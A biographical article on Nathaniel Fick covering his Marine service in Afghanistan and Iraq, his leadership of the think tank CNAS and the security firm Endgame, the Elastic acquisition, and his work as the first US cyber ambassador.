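# Nathaniel Fick: Marine officer, cybersecurity executive and first US cyber ambassador

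## Dartmouth and the Marine Corps, 1995–2003

Nathaniel Fick (born in Baltimore in 1977) is an American investor and former diplomat who served from September 2022 to January 2025 as the first US Ambassador at Large for Cyberspace and Digital Policy. An ambassador at large handles one subject across all countries instead of relations with a single country. Fick came to the post from the software business. Before that, he was a Marine officer who led platoons in Afghanistan and Iraq, and he later wrote a bestselling memoir about his service. Most of the dates below come from the career list in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Nathaniel Fick ’99*.

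| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1999–2003 | Marine Corps officer, first infantry, then reconnaissance |
| 2007 | Civilian instructor, Afghanistan Counterinsurgency Academy |
| 2007–2012 | Fellow, chief operating officer (2008) and chief executive (2009), Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank |
| 2011–2019 | Operating partner, Bessemer Venture Partners |
| 2012–2019 | Chief executive, Endgame, a security software company |
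| 2019–2021 | General manager for security, Elastic, which had bought Endgame |
| September 2022–January 2025 | US Ambassador at Large for Cyberspace and Digital Policy |
| December 2025–2026 | Chief strategy officer for equities, Cerberus Capital Management, an investment firm |

### From classics to Quantico

Fick went to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire planning to become a doctor. He failed a chemistry course in his first year (the lab ran on Friday nights from seven to ten, he told Matthew Power (2005), in *Q&A with Nathaniel Fick, author of One Bullet Away*) and switched to studying the ancient world. Sources disagree about his degree. The alumni magazine lists classics and government, while *Nathaniel Fick ’99 Discusses Cyber Threats, Military Career*, the college's report of a talk he gave in November 2025, lists ancient history with high honors. The disagreement may be partly over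 labels, since ancient history often sits inside a classics department, but that doesn't explain the mention of government.

His senior thesis was about the Athenian general Thucydides and what his history of the long war between Athens and Sparta implies for American foreign policy. By the time Fick wrote it, in his last year of college, he had already spent a summer in Marine training, so the thesis was probably not his reason for joining.

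Fick always cites a talk by Thomas Ricks, who covered the Pentagon for the Wall Street Journal and had just written a book about the Marines. A professor asked Ricks how he could support ROTC, which trains military officers on university campuses, at a place like Dartmouth, and whether it wouldn't militarize the college. "It will liberalize the military," Ricks replied, and argued that a democracy's armed forces ought to resemble its people. Fick tells the story in the first chapter of his memoir, reprinted by the radio station WFAE as *Excerpt* (2007), and he was still telling it in 2025. He also adopted Ricks's argument. When Power asked him about recruiting from elite colleges, he brought up Abu Ghraib, the prison where American soldiers abused Iraqi detainees, and said he would want decisions there made by someone who had other options and chose to serve.

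Fick has been less consistent about his motives. In his memoir, he writes that he felt born too late and "wanted to be a warrior." The year the book came out, he told Power the choice was "incrementalism at its worst" and said he had narrowed his options to the military and the Peace Corps. Twenty years later, he remembered feeling "adrift." These accounts can all be true, though the memoir's is the most dramatic.

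In the summer of 1998, between his junior and senior years, Fick went to Officer Candidates School at Quantico, Virginia. The school's purpose was to select officers as much as to teach them. The peacetime Corps needed a fixed number, so some candidates were bound to fail. The commanding officer told the class that his staff would create stress to find out who could think under it. A Sergeant Olds had the candidates empty their bags onto wet asphalt, then kicked over Fick's careful pile and left a boot print on his ironed shirt. Candidates in Fick's programme could still leave at the end of the summer. Fick, who had told his parents he would be joining a peacetime military, stayed in and was commissioned as a second lieutenant on 12 June 1999.

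### Two platoons

The company, the battalion and the generals above them set a platoon's mission and the rules for when its men may shoot. The lieutenant in charge decides how to carry out the order: who goes in front, what the vehicles carry, whether a car speeding toward the platoon is a threat, and when to object to his superiors. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of Fick's memoir, highlights a moment in Iraq when the platoon fired on speeding vehicles at his order. A lieutenant also depends on his men's willingness to follow him. "Command in battle isn't based on consensus. It's based on consent," Fick writes in a passage quoted by the blog *Observations*.

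His first command was the weapons platoon of Bravo Company, 1st Battalion, 1st Marines. It was in Darwin, in northern Australia, training with the Australian Army for humanitarian work in East Timor, until the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to *Iraq veteran, writer Fick '99 celebrated in HBO series* (2008), a profile in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, he served in Afghanistan from October 2001 to January 2002 alongside the Northern Alliance, the Afghan force then fighting the Taliban. His platoon helped recover a downed Black Hawk helicopter there. He told the paper that the United States had wasted "our last, best chance to get these guys in one place" when it left the assault on the caves of Tora Bora, where it believed al-Qaeda's leaders were hiding, to Afghan allies. Many people came to share that opinion, though Fick was a lieutenant at the time and the decision was made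 far above him.

Back home in 2002, Fick moved to reconnaissance, where, he told Power, officers often get to pick their own successors. The man who had led Second Platoon, Bravo Company, 1st Reconnaissance Battalion in Afghanistan picked him. Fick went through the training, took command of 23 men and flew with them to Kuwait in early February 2003.

Reconnaissance Marines normally avoid fighting. Small teams slip in, watch the enemy, may call in aircraft or artillery, and leave unseen. Major Michael Shoup, who directed air strikes for the battalion in Iraq, describes the work this way in *Comments on Generation Kill* (2008), and adds that the open terrain there made such secrecy very difficult. So the division used the battalion more like cavalry, in Humvees with heavy machine guns, to screen the main force and drive ahead to find the enemy. Shoup writes that only some of the Marines adjusted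 to this. Evan Wright, a Rolling Stone reporter who travelled with Fick's platoon, described the battalion's job as finding ambushes "by driving into them," a line quoted in South Carolina Public Radio's *Evan Wright Reporting on the Killer Elite* (2004).

On 25 March it found one outside the town of Al Gharraf. The U.S. Marine Corps' official history of the division, *With the 1st Marine Division in Iraq, 2003*, calls the low number of casualties remarkable given how much fire the Marines took.

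### The airfield at Qalat Sukkar

The next day the battalion was holding another town, Ar Rifa, so that the rest of its regiment could drive through. An order came to scout a military airfield about 25 kilometres away, near Qalat Sukkar. According to the division history published by Marine Corps University, a British brigade planned to land there by air and needed to know what was on the ground.

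The battalion could not leave Ar Rifa until near sunset because the units due to relieve it had stopped for fuel. It then drove through a night so dark that night-vision goggles barely worked, abandoned a vehicle that had slid off the track, and reached the access road around midnight. Teams went forward on foot to observe, but even walking was difficult. Then a passing aircraft reported armoured vehicles on the airfield, and Major General James Mattis, the division's commander, rang the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Steve Ferrando, and said he had to know what was there. Ferrando and two company commanders decided to attack instead of continuing to observe, relying on speed and surprise, and waited two hours for dawn.

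There was no armour. Shoup says the reported tanks were truck chassis parked on the runway to stop aircraft from landing, and he blames a habit of passing raw reports down the chain of command as if they were finished intelligence. The British landing never took place either.

Michael Massing retold the rest of the story in The New York Review of Books in December 2007, drawing on two accounts from inside Fick's platoon, Fick's memoir *One Bullet Away* (2005) and Wright's *Generation Kill* (2004). During the approach, Fick heard that under new rules of engagement the Marines were to treat everyone on the airfield as hostile, armed or not. He had learned in training that the free-fire zones of the Vietnam War, where American troops could shoot anyone they saw, were "immoral and counterproductive", and now he was driving into one. The order distressed him, but Massing does not report that he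 refused it or narrowed it for his own men, and there was very little time to do either. One of his Marines opened fire from a moving vehicle. Fick saw a distant blur of cars, camels and men with long sticks that might have been rifles.

The airfield was empty. Five Iraqis later came up to the Marines dragging two bundles that held teenage boys with gunshot wounds, one of them close to death. The platoon's medic found that the rounds were 5.56 mm, an American calibre. The Marines had mistaken shepherds carrying canes for men with rifles.

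Fick asked to send the boys to a field hospital. The major on duty told him that Ferrando was asleep and that nobody could disturb him. Fick could have accepted the refusal and blamed his superiors for what followed, but he and his men carried the boys on stretchers to the battalion headquarters and set them down in front of the major, who went to wake Ferrando. When Ferrando saw the boys, he ordered the evacuation at once. Massing calls the episode a small-scale mutiny and does not say whether the boys lived.

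In a November 2005 PBS NewsHour interview, *Nathaniel Fick One Bullet Away*, Fick described two tests he had used for decisions in combat. His Marines had to be able to look at themselves in the mirror for the rest of their lives, and he had to be able to tell the parents of a dead Marine, honestly, why their son had died. He said he wanted to save the boys for their own sake, but more importantly for the sake of his Marines. In the memoir he goes further and writes that the boys could die, but that he couldn't let them die in the platoon's hands. He could not undo the rule that had led to the shooting, but he could still influence whether his men would have to sit and watch the result.

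### Fick's account and Wright's

The official history supports the mission, the darkness, the hurry and the deserted runway. Its passage on the airfield mentions neither the rule nor the boys. The evidence for those comes from people who were with the platoon, chiefly Fick and Wright. Massing tells the episode as one story and notes no contradiction between their books, and Fick told Power that *Generation Kill* was "fundamentally accurate". This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than two independent accounts would be, because Fick wrote knowing what Wright had published. Wright's articles were in print by the autumn of 2003, and his book came out a year before Fick's.

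The books differ mostly in point of view. Wright rode in a sergeant's Humvee and told Shoup he wanted the "gritty, Lance Corporal view of war". He reports that he personally saw three civilians shot, that roughly 30,000 pounds of bombs were dropped at the battalion's request, and that the Marines killed dozens of people, if not hundreds. Fick gives the reasoning of the officer who had to act, which he told PBS a participant can convey and a reporter can't. Accounts of Wright's arrival also differ. In Massing's telling, Fick advised the reporter to get away from the senior officers and live with the men who did the shooting. Fick told Power he had been "adamantly opposed" to taking Wright, and changed his mind after the first firefight, when he found him on his hands and knees counting six bullet holes in his door.

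Massing lists the platoon's unarmoured Humvees among the reasons the airfield order upset the men. But Fick told Power that he and his platoon sergeant had been offered armoured ones and had turned them down to carry more fuel, water and ammunition. Roadside bombs were not yet a problem, and the choice was sensible for a long drive north, though less so for rushing an airfield that might have tanks on it.

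Shoup is the most useful critic of Wright's account. He says Wright embellished events that Shoup had described to him, blurred what he saw with what he heard, and dismissed nearly all the officers as fools or careerists. Wright describes the Marines flattening large sections of the town of Muwaffaqiyah with artillery, but Shoup says the damage was mostly confined to buildings by the bridge and came from bombs that another unit had called in the day before. Shoup also defends Ferrando, who ordered a preliminary inquiry every time civilians were hurt, partly to protect the Marines involved. The airfield story reflects worse on the major than on Ferrando, because Ferrando approved the evacuation as soon as he was awake.

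Shoup's broadest argument is weaker. The battalion had no dead and seven wounded in the campaign, and he concludes that the fighting and the leadership cannot have been as bad as Wright portrayed them. But the U.S. Marine Corps history describes the casualties at Al Gharraf as surprisingly light, which suggests the fighting was heavy at least that day. The number of wounded Marines also doesn't show how many Iraqis they hit.

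### Leaving, and the memoir

After Iraq, the Corps promoted Fick to captain and put him in charge of the Basic Reconnaissance Course. He checked strangers in the street for the bulge of a pistol or a bomb, and cried for no reason. "I thought I was losing my mind," he writes in a passage that Massing quotes. He admired the Marines who could go back to combat again and again, and had got hooked on the rush himself, but he says he left because he could not choose to keep going back for a whole career.

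Politics may have played some part. Wright thought that Fick had lost his belief in the mission by the time they reached Baghdad, where the platoon watched the looting and saw no American plan to stop it. Fick complained to Power that commanders had moved his men to a new neighbourhood every day or two, too fast to earn anyone's trust. He later took up this point in his work on counterinsurgency. By 2008 he was saying publicly that the invasion had distracted from the war in Afghanistan. But he did not resign in protest, and he told PBS that a professional who has sworn an oath to the Constitution sets his political views aside and does the job.

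He left the Marines as a captain in December 2003. PBS NewsHour also gives 2003, but the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine lists his service as 2000 to 2004. The magazine's starting year is too late, since he was commissioned in June 1999, so 2003 is the better date.

Accounts differ on why Fick began his memoir. He told PBS that he started writing to get the stories down before they faded, and told Power that friends had pushed him to write a book. The Dartmouth ties the decision to the death of Brent Morel, the officer Fick had helped choose as his successor. Morel died leading a counterattack around the time of the first Fallujah offensive in 2004.

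Fick worked from a near-daily journal, the tactical log his job required, and the maps he had marked up along the way. These records can establish where the platoon was and when. The memoir is also the best evidence of what Fick thought he was doing, but it cannot show what Ferrando knew that night or what the major would say in his own defence. Fick showed the text to men from the platoon, who approved it, but they had lived through the same events on the same side. He also acknowledges the limits of memory. He told PBS that his first firefight was "gray fuzz" and that after a fight five Marines would give him five different stories, all of them true.

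According to Poetry Foundation's *Nathaniel Fick*, *One Bullet Away* became a New York Times bestseller and one of the Washington Post's best books of 2005. It won the Colby Award in 2006. Kirkus Reviews noted that Fick took 65 men to war and brought them all back, and thought the book put the Marines in a flattering light. Massing, however, found it chilling, and quoted the question Fick had wanted to ask, "Thanks for what?", when strangers thanked him for his service.

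## Harvard, a think tank and a security company, 2004–2022

After leaving the Marines, Fick went to Harvard on the GI Bill, the federal programme that pays for veterans' education. He earned an MBA and a master's in public administration, both in 2008 according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine. During the same years, he taught at the Afghanistan Counterinsurgency Academy in Kabul.

He was also getting into politics. In October 2006 he spoke about Iraq at a hearing in Chicago held by the Democratic Policy Committee, a party body of the Senate's Democrats, who were then in the minority. Some biographies describe this as testimony before the Senate, but the body was not a Senate committee. On 28 August 2008 he addressed the Democratic convention in Denver, on the night Barack Obama accepted the nomination.

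### Counterinsurgency at CNAS

Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, who had both served in the Clinton administration, founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2007. Fick joined that year as a fellow and became chief operating officer in 2008. After Obama's election, he worked on the transition team at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to CNAS (2012). Flournoy then went to the Pentagon, and Obama chose Campbell for a senior State Department post. At its annual meeting in June 2009, CNAS announced that Fick, then 31, would replace Campbell as chief executive. The American Conservative's *One-Sided COIN* describes a crowd of 1,400 officers, contractors, lobbyists and officials at the meeting, with General David Petraeus on the stage.

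Petraeus was the best-known advocate of counterinsurgency, a way of fighting an armed movement that is trying to replace a government. Soldiers put protecting civilians ahead of hunting the movement's fighters, while the government tries to win those civilians' support by offering security and services. The theory is that people in a civil war tend to back whoever controls the place where they live.

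CNAS applied this to Afghanistan in *Triage*, a paper it released at the same meeting. Fick co-wrote it, although its CNAS web page lists only Andrew Exum, the former Army officer who led the work. An excerpt in Small Wars Journal's *The Next Twelve Months in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (2009) names Exum, Fick, Ahmed Humayun and David Kilcullen, and Exum credited all four when announcing the paper on CNAS's site. Fick evidently did some of the work, since Exum titled a blog post about the paper's press coverage *All those hours spent arguing with Fick and Kristin over line edits* (2009).

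The four argued that the coalition could not win control of all Afghanistan within a year. They wanted it to secure selected areas first and expand outward from them. They put protecting civilians first, even if that meant more American casualties, and wanted civilian advisers in Afghan ministries to reduce corruption. In Pakistan, they wanted the United States to stop drone strikes on anyone outside al-Qaeda and to build up the police. They wanted to judge the war more by how many civilians it protected than by how many troops it used.

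*Triage* took the purpose of the war as settled. In January, Fick, Kilcullen and colleagues (2009) had argued for that purpose in *Tell Me Why We're There?* They reduced American interests to "two no's": no sanctuary for terrorists with global reach, and no regional meltdown, which at its worst could end in nuclear war between Pakistan and India. Both required an Afghan system of government that could protect its own people. Fick and his colleagues expected the counterinsurgency to take five to ten years and need more troops.

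CNAS invited Andrew Bacevich, a historian at Boston University, to criticize *Triage* on a panel that included Fick. According to Katcher's *Live Blogging the CNAS Annual Conference*, Bacevich said that the United States had no vital interests in Afghanistan and that, even if it did, a long occupation would not serve them. He argued that the attackers of 2001 had succeeded because American intelligence and police failed to keep them out. He also said that Mexico was closer, more important and increasingly violent, yet nobody proposed sending 30,000 troops there.

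Tim Fernholz, reporting the panel for The American Prospect, answered that Mexico was much further from collapse and that Pakistan had nuclear weapons. Exum admitted in CNAS's *Whew* (2009) to "a lot of sympathy" for some of Bacevich's arguments, but thought they belonged in a debate about foreign policy at large. This is a fair defence of *Triage* but a weaker one of Fick, because his January brief was about the question Bacevich raised. The brief points out that al-Qaeda had settled in Afghanistan after America neglected the country, but does not discuss whether better defences at home would have achieved the same end for less.

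In December 2009 Obama ordered a counterinsurgency surge limited to 18 months, according to The Cipher Brief. In 2018 the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction published a grim review of the effort to stabilise the country, covered in Defense One's *What the Long, Corruption-Enabling, Mostly Failed Afghanistan-Stabilization Effort Tells Us* (2018). The Afghan government fell in August 2021. The war killed 2,448 American service members and more than 100,000 Afghans, according to Small Wars Journal's *Afghanistan, A History Already Forgotten* (2025).

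The strategy included no way to keep voters' support for as long as it needed. Fick and his co-authors had themselves warned in January 2009 that support was weakening in many NATO countries. Colonel Christopher Cavoli told the June panel that if the strategy worked, fighting would "increase dramatically" as insurgents lost their hold on the population. Voters who were already losing patience would have had to accept rising casualties as a sign of progress. Defenders of the strategy can reply that nobody gave it enough time. Petraeus complained that the White House had "just sprung" the timeline on the generals, and 18 months is far short of five years.

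CNAS moved away from counterinsurgency while Fick was still in charge. In an October 2011 report on defence cuts, it treated long counterinsurgency campaigns as unlikely in future and proposed savings in the Army and Marines, according to a Wired article that Small Wars Journal reposted.

The other complaint was about CNAS's donors, which included Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and other arms makers, as well as companies that supplied the wars. Common Dreams (2010) carried an investigation in which Fick confirmed by e-mail that KBR, a logistics contractor in Iraq and Afghanistan, had given $200,000. KBR was missing from the published donor list at the time. CNAS had recently released a report on wartime contracting, and two of its staff had followed it with an article urging the country to adapt to contractors on the battlefield. John Nagl, then CNAS's president, said that staff discussed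 the project with corporate donors but that the donors did not directly fund it.

Nagl's answer does not resolve the concern, because money for the general budget also pays for the building and salaries. The pattern continued after Fick left. *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (Responsible Statecraft, 2021) cites a review that ranked CNAS first among 50 think tanks for money received from defence contractors from 2014 to 2019. CNAS replied that it takes no institutional positions and has a policy of intellectual independence. None of this shows that CNAS argued for counterinsurgency because of its donors. *Triage* called for fewer drone strikes, and the 2011 report for a smaller military budget. The criticism of the missing disclosure is better founded, and Fick was responsible for that omission as chief executive.

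### What Endgame sold

In 2011, while still running CNAS, Fick became an operating partner at Bessemer Venture Partners, a venture capital firm. He worked with the managers of technology companies, according to his State Department biography (*Nathaniel C. Fick*, U.S. House of Representatives). The software company Endgame was one of Bessemer's investments, which probably helps explain how Fick, a think tank head with a business degree but no software career, came to run it. He left CNAS at the end of November 2012 but stayed on its board.

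Endgame was founded in 2008, and its early business was in zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about and so has had zero days to fix. Greenberg (2014) reported in Forbes that Endgame's hackers had spent years building zero-day exploits, code that uses such flaws to break in, and selling them to military and intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency. The exploits opened software from companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, and sold for millions of dollars. Endgame was much vaguer in public, and in the press release announcing Fick's appointment it spoke of meeting "the most demanding challenges" of the government's defence and intelligence organisations (Endgame, 2012).

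An exploit is most valuable while the flaw it uses is secret. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw and issues a fix, the exploit stops working on every machine that installs the fix. Buyer and seller therefore both want to keep the flaw from the maker, which leaves everyone else who runs the software exposed to any criminal or foreign agency that finds it. Intelligence agencies can answer that they need ways into their adversaries' computers. Whether that access is worth the risk depends mostly on how likely someone else is to find the flaw, which is hard to know in advance.

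Forbes called Endgame "the Blackwater of hacking", after the private security company whose guards killed Iraqi civilians in a Baghdad square in 2007. Fick inherited that reputation and Endgame's customers. CNAS described his new task as building Endgame's "commercial and federal business" and did not mention exploits. Fourteen months later, Greenberg described the task as moving the company into the much wider market for defensive products and getting rid of the nickname. The investors clearly wanted growth outside government. It is unclear whether they also told Fick to give up exploits or he persuaded them to do so.

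### Out of the exploit trade

Greenberg calls it Fick's first move. "The exploit business is a crummy business to be in," Fick told him in a coffee shop near Endgame's unmarked office in Arlington, Virginia. The company had never let a reporter into the office before. Fick said that business, reputation and his personal feelings were all reasons for the move. Greenberg writes that Fick's wars had left him with a distaste for violence.

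The business reasons alone would have been enough. A limited number of governments buy exploits, and an exploit can stop working the day the software's maker finds the flaw. A bank would also hesitate to install protective software from a company that profited from undisclosed flaws in the bank's other software. So the decision is weak evidence about Fick's ethics, and he did not present it as a sacrifice. The account of the decision also rests heavily on his word, since intelligence agencies do not announce what they have stopped buying, but the products Endgame sold next are better evidence.

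Endgame raised $23 million in March 2013, about three months after Fick arrived, and another $30 million in November 2014, according to Parsers VC, a database of venture deals. Fick also sold the company's government services arm to the consulting firm Accenture. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine lists Accenture as a buyer but gives neither a date nor a price. The sale fits the same plan, because a services business sells its employees' time and has to keep hiring to grow, whereas a software company can sell one product many times, which venture investors usually prefer.

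### Software for individual computers

Endgame's product was endpoint security, which defends the individual machines on a network, such as laptops and servers. Protection software tries to stop a malicious program before it does damage. Detection and response software is designed for attacks that get through. It monitors each machine and helps a security team find and remove intruders. Endgame eventually sold both, and pitched its product to teams that went "hunting" for intruders without waiting for an alarm.

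Its most visible customer was the US Air Force, which announced a $1.5 million pilot at the end of 2015 after a board of scientific advisers warned of weaknesses in military infrastructure. A year later the Air Force signed an $18.8 million contract (Hackett, 2016, *U.S. Air Force Inks $19 Million Cybersecurity Deal*). The software was to go onto many thousands of computers run by the service's cyber protection teams, which had already used it in exercises between attackers and defenders.

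Two industry analysts told Hackett that they knew of no bigger deal of its kind, though most buyers keep such contracts secret. One analyst said that these deals often cover three years, which would mean the Air Force was paying roughly $6 million a year, in a market that the research firm Gartner put at nearly $500 million. Endgame was a relative newcomer among some 30 sellers, competing with Carbon Black, CrowdStrike and Cylance as well as the old antivirus companies.

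The contract confirms the change of business, since an armed service had tested a defensive product for a year and then bought it in bulk. It is weaker evidence of progress in the commercial market Fick was supposed to open, because the buyer was again the American military. Fick told Hackett that parts of the Defense Department were among the world's earliest adopters of security technology, a view that also suited his business. By 2019 Endgame was advertising that its customers also included some of the world's largest companies, but it did not name them.

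### Machine learning

Older antivirus programs compare each file with a list of known threats, so they tend to miss anything new. A machine-learning system learns from many examples which characteristics distinguish harmful files from harmless ones, so it can classify a file it has never seen. Endgame used this method in its product, and its researchers published some of their work.

In 2018 two of them, Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth, released EMBER, a public dataset for training and testing such systems. Security companies usually kept their collections private, so outside researchers had trouble comparing methods. Ordinary commercial programs are under copyright and sharing live malware is dangerous, so Anderson and Roth published measurements of 1.1 million Windows files rather than the files themselves. They labelled 400,000 as malicious and 400,000 as harmless, and left 300,000 unlabelled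 for researchers studying how to learn from partly labelled data. They set aside 200,000 of the labelled files for testing. They also supplied a fairly simple model based on decision trees, which beat a neural network that read the raw contents of each file.

EMBER gave academics a common benchmark but did not test Endgame's product. Nothing suggests that Fick contributed to the research beyond employing the researchers and letting them publish.

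Anderson and Bobby Filar, both on Fick's staff, also helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in February 2018, more than four years before Fick became a diplomat. Its 26 authors came from universities, companies and think tanks, including CNAS. Its central argument was that some attacks are rare because they take skilled people a lot of time, such as writing a convincing fraudulent message to one particular victim. If AI does that work, more attackers can carry out these attacks and aim at more people. The report urged researchers to consider how others might misuse their results, and asked governments to work more closely with researchers.

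### The sale to Elastic

Elastic, known for its search software, announced in June 2019 that it would buy Endgame for $234 million. Many customers already used Elastic's software to search security records, and that month the company had launched a product that gathers those records from across a network. Endgame would add protection on the machines themselves. Fick said in the announcement that the deal would take Endgame's platform "to another level".

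The sale closed on 8 October 2019. Elastic's *Notes to the Unaudited Pro Forma Condensed Combined Financial Information*, a regulatory filing, gives the terms. In the table below, the share value is the number of shares issued multiplied by the price used in the deal, and the figure for options is the remainder.

| Part of the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2,218,694 Elastic shares at $89.3836 each | about $198.3 million |
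| Repayment of Endgame's debt | $20.4 million |
| Endgame's costs in making the sale | $5.9 million |
| Withholding taxes | $2.8 million |
| Fund for the sellers' representative | $0.4 million |
| Endgame stock options taken over by Elastic | about $6.2 million |
| Total | $234.0 million |

Endgame's owners were therefore paid almost entirely in Elastic stock, while the cash went to lenders, advisers and tax authorities. The $89.38 share price was an average over 20 trading days. Elastic's shares closed at $84.12 on the day of the sale, so the shares the owners received were worth about $12 million less than the headline price implied. Elastic also held back about 11 percent of those shares for 18 months to cover any claims against the sellers.

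The price is more than four times the $53 million that Endgame raised in Fick's first two years, but this comparison overstates the return. The company already had venture investors when he arrived, so the total they put in was higher. Some of the Elastic shares went to holders of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into stock, and some went to awards for retaining staff. On the other hand, whatever Accenture paid adds to the return. Endgame's debt rose from $14 million in June to $20.4 million at closing, which may mean that it was still spending more than it earned.

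Its rivals sold for much more. BlackBerry bought Cylance for $1.4 billion in early 2019, and VMware paid $2.1 billion for Carbon Black that October. Both were larger businesses, so the higher prices do not show that Fick sold too cheaply. He took a company with a bad name and few possible customers and made it one that a public software company wanted to own, though he did not make it a market leader.

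Several Endgame executives took jobs at Elastic, and Fick became general manager of its security business. A week after the sale closed, Elastic launched its version of Endgame's product. Customers who installed Elastic's software on a machine to collect security data could now also use it to protect that machine. Elastic's announcements describe the products in detail but give little sign of which decisions were Fick's.

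Dartmouth Alumni Magazine says Fick was at Elastic through 2021, while some other accounts say 2022. His State Department biography gives no end date. President Joe Biden nominated him as cyber ambassador in June 2022.

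## Building the State Department's cyber bureau, 2022–2025

The post was new, and its bureau was two months old. The State Department had employed a coordinator for cyber issues since 2011, but telecommunications policy, cybercrime and internet freedom belonged to other offices under other senior officials. In 2019 some members of Congress proposed a single office for security, the digital economy and internet freedom, while the department planned a smaller bureau for security alone. Love-Grayer (2025) gave this history to a House subcommittee in *Cyber Diplomacy*, on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO had criticised the department's plan twice, for not consulting the other agencies that work on the subject and for having no evidence to justify its design. The department addressed both criticisms in 2021, under Biden, and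 opened the broader Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022.

At a breakfast with reporters a year later, Fick described the bureau's four areas as cybersecurity, digital policy, emerging technology and digital freedom (Defense Writers Group, 2023). Digital policy covered the cables, data centres, satellites and wireless networks that make up the physical internet. Emerging technology meant AI, quantum science and biotechnology. Digital freedom was supposed to be part of the other three areas, so that their policies would be based on human rights.

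Fick thought cyber policy needed its own bureau because technology now affected every other part of foreign policy. In *From 'Generation Kill' to driving digital diplomacy*, an autumn 2022 interview with CyberScoop, he said he wanted diplomats in charge partly because he had lived with the consequences of failed diplomacy as a young Marine.

Staffing was uneven across the bureau's areas. According to GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), the security and communications units had 37 people each, and the digital freedom unit had six. CyberScoop had told Fick that some people doubted he would care much about digital freedom, and he conceded that, as a former Marine and security executive, he had to prove himself on it. The unit's small size does not show that he neglected the issue, since a separate human rights bureau also worked on internet freedom. In January 2023, the department gave much of the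 work on emerging technology to a new special envoy's office.

### The aims he set

On 3 August, Fick (2022) set out three aims before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Opening Statement for Nathaniel Fick*. The first was to have states keep to the rules of online conduct that all UN members had endorsed, with real consequences for those that launched attacks or sheltered criminals. The second was a digital economy in which American companies could compete on equal terms, data moved freely across borders and technical standards were open. The third was to promote digital freedom against governments that use technology for repression. He also promised to build the bureau into a strong institution.

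None of the aims had a numerical target or a deadline, so claims of progress on them are difficult to prove.

The committee sent Fick's nomination to the full Senate on 14 September (Congressional Record, *Executive Reports of Committees*, 2022), and the Senate approved it by voice vote the next day. Senator Rob Portman worried that the government already had too many cybersecurity chiefs, according to SC Media's *First US cyber ambassador confirmed by Senate*. Fick took the oath on 21 September.

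### Making the work outlast him

Fick, a political appointee who would leave with the president if not earlier, called himself "a short-timer" and said the bureau could succeed only if career diplomats came to see its work as good for their careers. He told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Advancing Cyber Diplomacy* (2023) symposium that he would have failed if he built only a centre of excellence in Washington, because the people who mattered were in the embassies.

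Fick took his model from the military. American special operations went badly wrong in the years around 1980, most famously at Desert One, during the abandoned attempt to rescue hostages in Iran. Fick blamed these failures partly on the services not working well together. In 1986, the Goldwater-Nichols Act required officers to serve in a joint post, alongside the other services, before they could become generals or admirals. Fick said the weakest tenth of colonels had previously hidden in joint posts while they waited to retire, but after the act the best tenth competed for them.

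In April 2023 the department created a "skill code" for technology work, so that diplomats who spent a couple of years on it would get credit in their personnel records. This was a much weaker incentive than Goldwater-Nichols, which made a joint post a condition of promotion. Fick wanted to go further, and told the Senate he could imagine every credible candidate for ambassador having to show some understanding of technology. The department later added fluency in cyber issues to its criteria for choosing ambassadors, according to GAO, but other considerations can still outweigh it.

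The bureau set up a training course at the Foreign Service Institute, the State Department's school, and aimed to have a trained officer in every embassy by the end of 2024. Fick said there were several applicants for each place. An official told GAO that the bureau had trained more than 250 officers by March 2025. That total suggests that the bureau came close to its goal, but it does not show how many embassies had a trained officer at any one time, because diplomats change posts every few years.

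The bureau stayed small. Fick counted 115 staff in April 2023 and expected about 30 more. GAO lists 92 funded positions for fiscal year 2022 and 108 for each of the next two years. Fick's figure may include staff paid from outside the bureau's budget. Congress let him hire 25 people through a faster process, which he used to recruit from companies.

GAO concluded in January 2024 that the new structure had put the department in a better position to pursue its goals. Its examples came mostly from State officials, who said an ambassador could meet more senior foreign officials than a coordinator could, and that cyber issues now got more attention within the department. GAO also found that the bureau was still working out how to divide responsibilities with other offices. Its work overlapped with the human rights bureau's on free speech online and with the special envoy's on AI. Officials said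 they had left some roles shared on purpose and divided the work case by case.

### Telecoms and "digital solidarity"

Fick's first trip, days after he took the oath, was to Bucharest to gather votes for Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American running for secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The agency's outgoing head was Chinese, and her opponent was a former Russian deputy minister who had also been an executive at Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. Bogdan-Martin won, and Fick called it the bureau's first victory, though he also said the US government had campaigned for a long time before he arrived.

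Fick regularly cited the loss of the network equipment market as a warning. In the mid-1990s, he said, American, European, Japanese and South Korean companies had a lead that looked unbeatable, but two decades of Chinese subsidies to Huawei destroyed it. Western suppliers still could not match Huawei's opening price. Fick argued that buyers should consider the equipment's lifetime cost, including upgrades, support and political risk, and he wanted help with financing to narrow the price gap. The argument did not always persuade even allies. At the 2023 Munich Security Conference, he noted, the mobile phone tower on top of the conference hotel contained Huawei equipment.

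Fick did not want to make countries choose sides. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he urged Americans to stop presenting every technology question as a contest with China or Russia. He thought that states aligned with neither camp, which he called middle-ground states, would join the United States more readily if they could say they were doing it for their own citizens. For the same reason, he opposed a proposed club of a dozen or so "techno-democracies", which he thought would turn into an argument over who was in and who was out. He preferred to work through existing bodies such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

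The department called this approach "digital solidarity" and put it at the centre of the international cyberspace strategy it released in May 2024. In The Record's *America's cyber ambassador on how to spend $50 million in foreign aid*, Fick explained the term as the idea that like-minded countries "need to hang together" on technology. The clearest example was in the Pacific, where Google was laying a long undersea cable. The United States and its partners paid to add branches to small island countries during construction, because adding them later would cost far more. One branch reached Tuvalu in December 2024.

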